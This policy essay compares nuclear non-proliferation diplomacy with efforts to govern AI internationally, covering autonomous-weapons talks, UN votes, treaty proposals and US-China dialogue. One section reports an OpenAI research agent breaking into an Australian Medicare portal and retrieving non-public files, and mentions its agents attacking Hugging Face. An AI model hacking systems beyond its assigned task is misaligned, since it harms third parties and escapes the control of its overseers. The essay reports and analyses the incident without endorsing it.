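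According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), the organisers of the 22-country call for international oversight of AI deliberately left out a slowdown or pause. The governments exposed to the risk thus asked for less than the head of a leading developer had. In the 1960s, by contrast, Mexico and Sweden demanded more than the superpowers would give. The caution may partly reflect Stubb's hope that the United States and China will join. Many of the signatories also want AI's economic benefits.

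Neither country signed, nor did Britain or France. Trump was insisting that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's embassy in Washington said the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, but did not offer to slow down. Britain has taken smaller steps of its own. It is considering a law on reporting serious AI incidents and will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

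AI companies that call for regulation or a slower pace may not be sincere. A leading developer may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and it gives up nothing by calling for a slower pace while competitors keep going. But a company can sincerely want to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. Non-developer states could help with this problem, since a testing rule for an entire market applies to every company that sells there. A company that wants such a rule would be helped by it more than pressured.

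The difference favours non-developer states on this condition, but only within the companies. A chief executive who is frightened of AI cannot commit the American government to a pause, which it may see as helping China. In that respect, the government's attitude to AI is fairly similar to its attitude to missiles in the 1960s.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 a test of an American AI system affected a government that had no part in it. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

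Ministers called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

The notification was slow on both sides, as emails later tabled in parliament show. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the events:

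- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of past agent activity.
- On 10 September, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office heard about it.

Albanese announced the breach later that month. He set up a taskforce and ordered a forensic investigation with help from Australia's digital intelligence agency. A parliamentary committee called OpenAI to a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to come and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). When Australia sued France over its nuclear tests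 in 1973, France did not appear in court.

Australia had much less power to punish OpenAI. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review. It plans a safety regulator that could fine companies for breaching security duties, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. It is also considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. These are still mostly plans, and the government intends to introduce its national AI standards to parliament in 2027.

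Albanese began this change of policy two months before he learned of the breach. Australia had abandoned mandatory rules for high-risk AI in December 2025, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes, but he reversed course in July 2026. The breach probably made the rules stricter and easier to pass.

OpenAI changed its conduct. Kwon said it now monitored models in real time during training and would notify victims before it fully understood an incident. It told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. These gains are procedural, like the reporting duties that non-nuclear states won at review conferences, but they came much faster. Australia's pressure was only part of the reason. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had attacked Hugging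 Face, an American AI platform, in July, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

A ban on selling the model in Australia would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had not released it. To address this kind of risk, a government would have to make a company's sales depend on how it trains and tests its systems internally. The government would also need a way to find out what happened. Australia and New Zealand could measure fallout from French nuclear tests with their own instruments. But at the October hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

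Harm of this kind gives non-developer states a concrete grievance that their own laws can address. It is still far too mild to provoke a reaction like the one to Hiroshima. A worse incident would strengthen their case, but only after they had suffered the harm.

### Treaties and the speed of AI

Ireland first proposed a non-proliferation treaty in 1959, and the NPT entered into force 11 years later, in 1970. The ban treaty also took 11 years, from the sentence on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in the NPT review conference's 2010 final document to entry into force in 2021. At that rate, a treaty that grew out of the leaders' call of September 2026 would take effect in 2037.

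Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will be able to perform most skilled work. Some expect it before 2030, and others around the middle of the century. If the first group is right, a treaty that took as long as the nuclear ones would arrive in 2037, long after the decisions it was supposed to influence. If the second group is right, 2037 might be early enough, though negotiators would still have to write rules for systems that nobody had built yet. New START limited missiles and bombers, which take years to develop and deploy, but an AI treaty that named today's largest models might be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

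Negotiations can go faster when the participants already agree. Governments wrote the landmine treaty within about a year of Canada's invitation, and the talks on the nuclear ban treaty lasted only about a month. Governments finished both quickly because they did not wait for the United States, Russia or China, whose consent would matter most for AI.

The speed of AI progress is less of a problem for national rules. Australia went from rejecting mandatory safeguards to promising them in about seven months, and the EU already has its law. Fast progress also makes early decisions more important. If chip-making chokepoints are temporary, as Horowitz and Kahn believe, a state that waits a decade to use one may no longer have it. The pace of AI weakens slow collective methods most and favours governments that can act under powers they already have.

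### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Horowitz and Kahn reject nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium met that condition, and in their view nothing in AI does. They also worry that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical work.

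Much of Horowitz and Kahn's argument is persuasive, particularly on software, but their point about access looks weaker after June 2026, when the US government showed that it could cut foreigners off from the best American models by giving an order to a company. Developers that keep a model on their own servers can exclude people from it quite effectively, at least until a rival produces something similar. Horowitz and Kahn also allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its first owner a lasting advantage like that of nuclear weapons, though they consider the idea unproven.

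Proposed alternatives to the nuclear model include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Both are relevant to leverage. The FDA, for example, has power over foreign companies because they cannot sell a new medicine in the United States without its approval. Countries that apply similar rules to AI would also be using access to their markets as leverage, and they would not need a nuclear model to do so.

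In a 2023 article in Asterisk, Carl Robichaud accepted that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons can break down quickly. Inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like, he wrote, but experts have not agreed on which AI activities are unsafe. He still drew three lessons: weak early rules can grow stronger, regulators should look for chokepoints, and norms of restraint matter. The first lesson is encouraging, but by his account strengthening the nuclear regime took three decades and several shocks, including India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

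Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds. She finds that researchers often use it in ways that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. They use it to describe rivalry and deterrence, to learn which approaches failed, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her description is fair, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because similarities and differences both count in its favour. The comparison is more useful when researchers identify a particular condition, such as control of a harbour or a market, and ask whether a government today meets it.

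Hatz sorts the literature into four subjects, none of which is the bargaining power of states without the technology. This gap matters because the nuclear regime succeeded mainly in limiting how many states got the bomb. Robichaud notes that efforts to restrain the arsenals of states that already had it went less well. States that don't develop AI face a similar problem of restraining those that already have the technology, since their main concern is what the United States, China and the companies there will build next.

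## Attempts to apply these methods to AI

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has gone further than any other effort in applying the nuclear ban's methods to AI. It has won large majorities at the UN since 2023, and in November 2026 it won a two-year mandate to write an instrument that may not bind any state. The proposals for frontier AI are mostly drafts and open letters. The United States and China have begun to talk to each other about AI without inviting other countries.

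### How the humanitarian method reached autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses software and sensors to choose a target and attack it without a person's approval. In 2013 Human Rights Watch, which had helped lead the campaign against landmines, started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with several other groups. A year later governments began discussing the weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's weak landmine rules had led Canada to start separate talks in 1996.

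Several veterans of the nuclear ban have joined efforts to restrict autonomous weapons. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat, organised the 2014 Vienna conference on the effects of nuclear weapons and presided over the first meeting of the ban treaty's members. In April 2024 he organised another conference in Vienna, where more than 140 states discussed autonomous weapons. Beatrice Fihn, who ran ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, now campaigns on autonomous weapons through Lex International.

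Campaigners also reused the argument about what the weapons would do to people, a subject on which the Red Cross has more authority than a defence ministry. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, doubts that a machine can read the signs that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, and is therefore protected by the Geneva Conventions. In Vienna, the Austrian hosts issued the closing summary on their own responsibility so that no delegation could block it, as Mexico had done at Nayarit in 2014. Latin American, Caribbean and West African governments issued regional declarations in support of a treaty.

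The campaigners' demand is narrower than the demand to ban nuclear weapons. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest. An army could still keep a system that shoots down incoming missiles. The proposal is therefore closer to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which the CCW's parties adopted by consensus, than to a treaty that asks a nuclear power to give up its main deterrent.

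The major military powers also have more reason to want restraint from other states on autonomous weapons than on frontier AI. Dozens of countries could build an armed drone that finds its own targets, and human rights groups warn that terrorists and repressive police forces could use one too. So far, though, the major powers seem to value their own freedom to develop these weapons more than other states' restraint.

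### The votes in New York

Austria took a resolution on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly in 2023. The table shows votes in the full Assembly and in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
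| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, the United States and four others |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United States |

The figures come, in order, from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The full Assembly also adopted the 2023 text, by 152 votes to four, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

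The majority has hardly changed in size, but its demands have grown. In 2023 these states asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. By October 2026 they were calling for negotiations. Keeping 163 votes for a stronger demand is an achievement, particularly since the same committee gave 123 to nuclear ban talks in 2016.

The opposition has become more important. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against the next two. Israel abstained in 2023 and later voted no. China abstained in 2026, which fits the "carefully cultivated ambiguity" described by a French researcher quoted in The Straits Times.

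The majority was smaller on a related subject. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems that include AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and North Korea voted no. The United States rejected the Assembly's demand even though President Joe Biden had agreed with China's Xi Jinping in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

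### Deadlock in Geneva

None of these votes can start a negotiation in Geneva, because the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed major military powers when the convention's sixth review conference failed to open talks in December 2021. In 2025 it named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that had repeatedly blocked a negotiating mandate.

An expert group did produce a draft, which its members call the "rolling text". In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The group adopted its final version a year later, after Russia and the United States had insisted on cuts. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists what disappeared:

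- the references to designing and developing the weapons, which leaves their use
- international law other than the law of armed conflict
- ethical considerations
- the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable

American and Soviet diplomats had cut Mexico's draft of Article VI in much the same way in 1967, removing anything others could later use to accuse them. Human Rights Watch still thought enough remained to begin negotiations.

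The convention's seventh review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on binding rules, and around 100 countries wanted such rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines. Russia objected on the first morning to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Its objection blocked the agenda and forced the parties to cancel some of the formal meetings.

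The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties agreed that an expert group would spend two years developing an instrument by consensus and then recommend whether it should be binding. The procedural dispute also kept them from carrying out the review conference's purpose, which was to examine how the existing convention was working.

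Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Fihn said the parties were putting off a decision, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Fihn's description seems more accurate, because the parties have only set a date, as they did for the expert group's previous mandate, and any one of them can let it pass. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had already set a deadline of 2026 for a binding treaty, with no visible effect on the states that opposed one.

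Diplomats blamed Russia most. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's report, says negotiators thought Russia was obstructing deliberately, while American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. That may be a fair description of how the two delegations behaved, but the United States also resisted a binding treaty, and Russia's conduct meant it did not have to block one alone.

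#### Why the majority has not walked out

Frustrated governments moved negotiations on landmines and cluster munitions out of the same forum, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded states in August that they had another procedure available if consensus failed. Some observers and former military officials now say states should prepare for a process outside the convention. The General Assembly could vote to start one, as it did for nuclear weapons in December 2016.

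The 163 governments that voted for negotiations would not necessarily all negotiate without the main military powers. Many of them make weapons that use AI. Press accounts disagree about where France and Germany stand. WGCU lists them among at least 50 states that want a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 puts them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the arms producers that preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany may want binding rules eventually and a non-binding agreement for now. If a campaign for a treaty lost its arms producers, most of the treaty's members would be promising not to use weapons they do not have.

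The two-year mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. Waiting is riskier than it was with nuclear weapons, whose owners had built their arsenals long before anyone proposed a ban. Militaries are buying AI-assisted drones now, and if autonomous ones become ordinary equipment, armies that depend on them will have to give them up under a treaty. The states that left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 showed that governments may abandon a ban on weapons they think they need.

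### Frontier AI on the pattern of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Several proposals for AI try to reproduce the NPT's bargain, in which non-nuclear states accepted limits in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and restraint by the nuclear powers. These proposals put more emphasis on restraint by the leaders than the NPT did.

The most detailed attempt is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members all stop developing more capable AI but keep using existing systems that are safe. The draft would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require supervision of training above 10²². The ceiling is a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ or so operations that OpenAI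 probably used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

Inspectors would check compliance mainly by keeping track of chips. Owners of any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and move it to a monitored site. By a rough calculation, sixteen H100s running at about 40 per cent of their rated speed perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in 18 days but need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would therefore prevent a developer hiding a cluster just below it from training a prohibited model in any useful time, unless the developer secretly linked many such clusters.

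MIRI's draft is much closer to what India and Sweden asked for in the 1960s than to what they got. The leading states would accept the same ceiling and inspectors as everyone else, so the agreement depends almost entirely on Washington and Beijing. MIRI writes that the political will does not yet exist. Other states would matter mostly as possible holdouts. A country with large data centres could spoil the agreement by staying out, so its signature has some value, while a country without them would be in the position of a small non-aligned state in 1968.

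In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a more modest version called "Chips for Peace", after President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The United States and its allies would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use their hold on chip production to stop outsiders from undercutting them. States that wanted access would have to accept the safety rules. The arrangement resembles Article IV of the NPT with a condition added by the suppliers, and it works only while they keep their word. Washington's order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, gives any government reason to doubt a promise of access.

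So far, governments have adopted the supply controls of such an arrangement but not the restraint. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The ten governments will cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* reports that all ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that by then had 26 signatories, while China's rival organisation had 37 members. The partners include Japan, which supplies chip-making equipment, and South Korea, which dominates advanced memory. They committed to protecting an American-led industry and apparently asked for no safety measures in return. Their agreement resembles nuclear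 export controls without the disarmament obligation in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Frontier AI on the pattern of the ban

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was released in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and senior AI researchers. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI developer or user may do, with strong enforcement. Its organisers offered examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or building systems that copy themselves without permission, but left governments to decide the final list.

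The Red Lines call resembles Austria's Humanitarian Pledge of 2014, whose vagueness helped it win the support of 127 governments. But the call's signatories were individuals, who can't negotiate or vote at the UN, and it gave governments fifteen months to reach an agreement, which would have been very fast even for willing ones. No agreement was in sight by late November 2026. The nearest official response, the appeal that Norway and Finland published in September, contained no red lines.

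*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in late 2025 by the London AI company Conjecture and its allies, proposes a far more aggressive plan. A coalition of middle powers, initially without the United States or China, would ban work towards superintelligence at home and pressure all other countries to join. Members would restrict exports of AI-related goods to outsiders and imports of their AI services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would jointly escalate through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

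This plan penalizes countries for staying outside, which the nuclear ban did not. Acting together also addresses the problem of 1995, when each government faced American displeasure alone, because retaliation would be spread over the whole coalition. But the plan requires more nerve than non-nuclear states have ever shown. They did not embargo the United States over its arsenal even when they believed a nuclear war might kill their own populations. Many countries with useful exports are American allies, and in November 2026 some were signing Pax Silica's declaration.

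The self-defence clause is the weakest part. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would count training a model as one. The attacks on nuclear research sites in Iran in 2025 and 2026 are a precedent, but they were carried out by two nuclear-armed states against a country without the bomb. Middle powers without the bomb would be threatening to attack nuclear-armed states.

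Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's plan for a joint market with common safety tests would impose a milder penalty, since a company that refused would lose only customers. Other recent writing on middle powers focuses less on restraining the leaders. Brookings wants these countries to act collectively to preserve their choice between American and Chinese technology, and Chatham House wants Britain to help them cooperate. Even if such cooperation succeeded, these governments might still have no influence on what the leading companies train next.

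| Proposal | Who would be bound | What non-developer states could withhold or impose | How others would check | Closest nuclear episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft (2025) | All members, led by the United States and China | Their signatures, and control of chips on their soil | Chip registers and inspections | The packages India and Sweden wanted in the 1960s |
| Chips for Peace (2024) | Developers in member states, and states that want access | Chip-making exports, for the few that have them | National regulators and export controls | Article IV, with inspections as a condition of supply |
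| Red Lines (2025) | Every state and developer, if governments agree | Public condemnation | Left to the negotiators | The Humanitarian Pledge |
| Conjecture's coalition (2025) | Members first, then outsiders through pressure | AI-related trade, then all trade | Monitoring among members, and intelligence on outsiders | The ban treaty, with sanctions added |
| LaForge and Orr's joint market (2026) | Companies that sell in it | Customers | Safety tests and independent audits | New Zealand's closed ports |

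The last row has the best nuclear precedent, because New Zealand needed no one's consent to close its harbours. But the US Navy had other ports, and a company likewise has other markets unless many countries act at once, as LaForge and Orr propose.

### The American-Chinese dialogue and the drafts of 1967

In September 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington and set up what the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and create a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not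 open up its technology to its rival.

In a speech on 10 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the talks to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the incident channel was still not working, and officials had relied on calling one another directly.

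The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first promise covers every decision, down to a single drone choosing a target, while the second would leave minor actions to machines. No text has been published, so outsiders cannot tell which promise the presidents made.

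Trump spoke both against and for AI regulation that week. He told the assembled Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the summit he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

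This resembles 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked out a treaty privately before showing it to anyone else. The difference is that Mexico and Sweden had a chance to influence that treaty, because the superpowers had put a draft before a committee and needed other states' votes and ratifications.

Today's dialogue has no draft, no committee and nothing for a third country to sign. The closest nuclear precedent is probably the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 to avoid misunderstandings during a crisis. The hotline benefited the whole world, but it gave non-nuclear states no leverage because the superpowers did not need their cooperation.

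The United States and China also lack the kind of common aim that made the NPT possible. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit how many countries had the bomb. Bessent now calls Chinese models "dangerous" and blames them for AI-based attacks, while Xi encourages other countries to use open-source AI and has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. If the United States and China came to fear other people's use of the same models, they would need other governments to control those models, and those governments could demand concessions in return. A serious attack by a criminal group using an open model might create that shared fear.

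Bilateral talks can even remove a chance for progress in other forums. According to Antena 3, the American delegation at the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons mentioned that Trump and Xi were discussing human control that same week, but still hesitated to accept a binding treaty. A private understanding let Washington say it was dealing with the problem.

There are some smaller openings. The American and Chinese leaders were both due to attend the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and Britain presides over the group in 2027. Australia and Singapore both signed the American supply-chain declaration and, within days, agreed to or discussed cooperation on AI with China. They could ask both powers to extend the incident channel to any country that an incident affects. Australia waited almost three months to hear of the Medicare breach, and a channel limited to Washington and Beijing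 would not have shortened that wait. The nuclear powers have sometimes granted requests that asked little of them, and neither the United States nor China would have to slow its AI development to agree to this one.

### An illustration: one agreement, with and without teeth

The following example is invented. Suppose non-developer states offer a developer state cooperation worth 6 a year to it, made up of data-centre sites, chip-making machinery and controls on their own companies. In return it promises three things:

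- to notify affected governments of serious incidents within 72 hours, which costs it 1 a year
- to let outsiders test its companies' models before release, which costs it 3
- to limit the size of its largest training runs, which costs it 9

Negotiators can write these promises into a weak agreement or a strong one.

| Feature | Weak version | Strong version | Nuclear success | Nuclear failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
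| Duration | Permanent | Ends after five years unless a majority votes to renew it | The NPT's 25-year term forced a decision in 1995 and brought some concessions | The parties then made the treaty permanent and could not use the vote again |
| Milestones | "At an early date" | Notification by month 6, testing by month 18, the training limit by month 36 | Governments finished the test-ban text in 1996, as they had promised | The talks on fissile material that they promised within five years never began |
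| Penalty for missing one | Criticism at a review conference | Cooperation worth 4 a year stops automatically | Suppliers made nuclear exports depend on inspections | Article VI has no penalty, and the powers refused Sweden's request for one |

Breaking an undated promise embarrasses a government only slightly, because the government can always claim to be working on it. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 a year for each such promise, and 2 for missing a definite date. With an expiry date, each broken promise also adds a one-in-four chance that the others refuse to renew, in which case the remaining cooperation is lost. The developer state keeps a promise if breaking it would do the state more harm, and it signs only if signing leaves it better off.

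| Version | Expected loss per broken promise | Promises kept | Net gain from signing all three | Net gain if the training limit is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, undated, no penalty | 0.5 | None | 4.5 | 5 |
| With dates | 2 | Notification | 1 | 3 |
| With dates and expiry | 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3.5 | Notification and testing | −1.5, so it refuses | 2 |
| With dates, expiry and penalty | 2 + 4 + ¼ × 2 = 6.5 | Notification and testing | −4.5, so it refuses | 2 |

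The developer state readily signs the first version because it would lose almost nothing by breaking it, which is roughly how the superpowers saw Article VI. The developer state refuses the strongest version as long as the training limit is included, just as the powers of 1968 said that insisting on specific disarmament measures would mean no treaty. Without the limit, it signs and keeps both remaining promises. Non-developer states would have to choose between a large promise that the developer state could easily break and two small ones that it would keep. They could also offer more, but for the full agreement to be worth signing and keeping, their cooperation would have to be worth more than 13 a year, and the loss from breaking the training limit would have to rise above 9.

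The expiry date is more fragile than the penalty, although the two look equally effective in the table. It works only if the developer state believes the others might let the agreement lapse. They would lose the notifications and tests too, so they would hesitate, as most states did in 1995. If the chance of a lapse falls from one in four to one in ten, the loss from breaking a promise under dates and expiry drops to 2.6, and outside testing is no longer worth its cost of 3. With the penalty added, the loss is still 6.2.

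An expiry date can also end provisions worth keeping. When New START expired in February 2026, so did the last treaty limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this by letting the developer state's benefits expire while the duty to report incidents continues.

The penalty's weak point is that governments have to decide to apply it. Many nuclear suppliers waived their inspection rule for India once the United States wanted them to. An automatic penalty is harder to waive than one that needs a vote, and each government could write it into its own export and planning laws, which no developer state can veto. The Netherlands would still have to stop ASML's deliveries to American customers as soon as the clause took effect, knowing that Washington could respond by cutting off Dutch access to American AI models.
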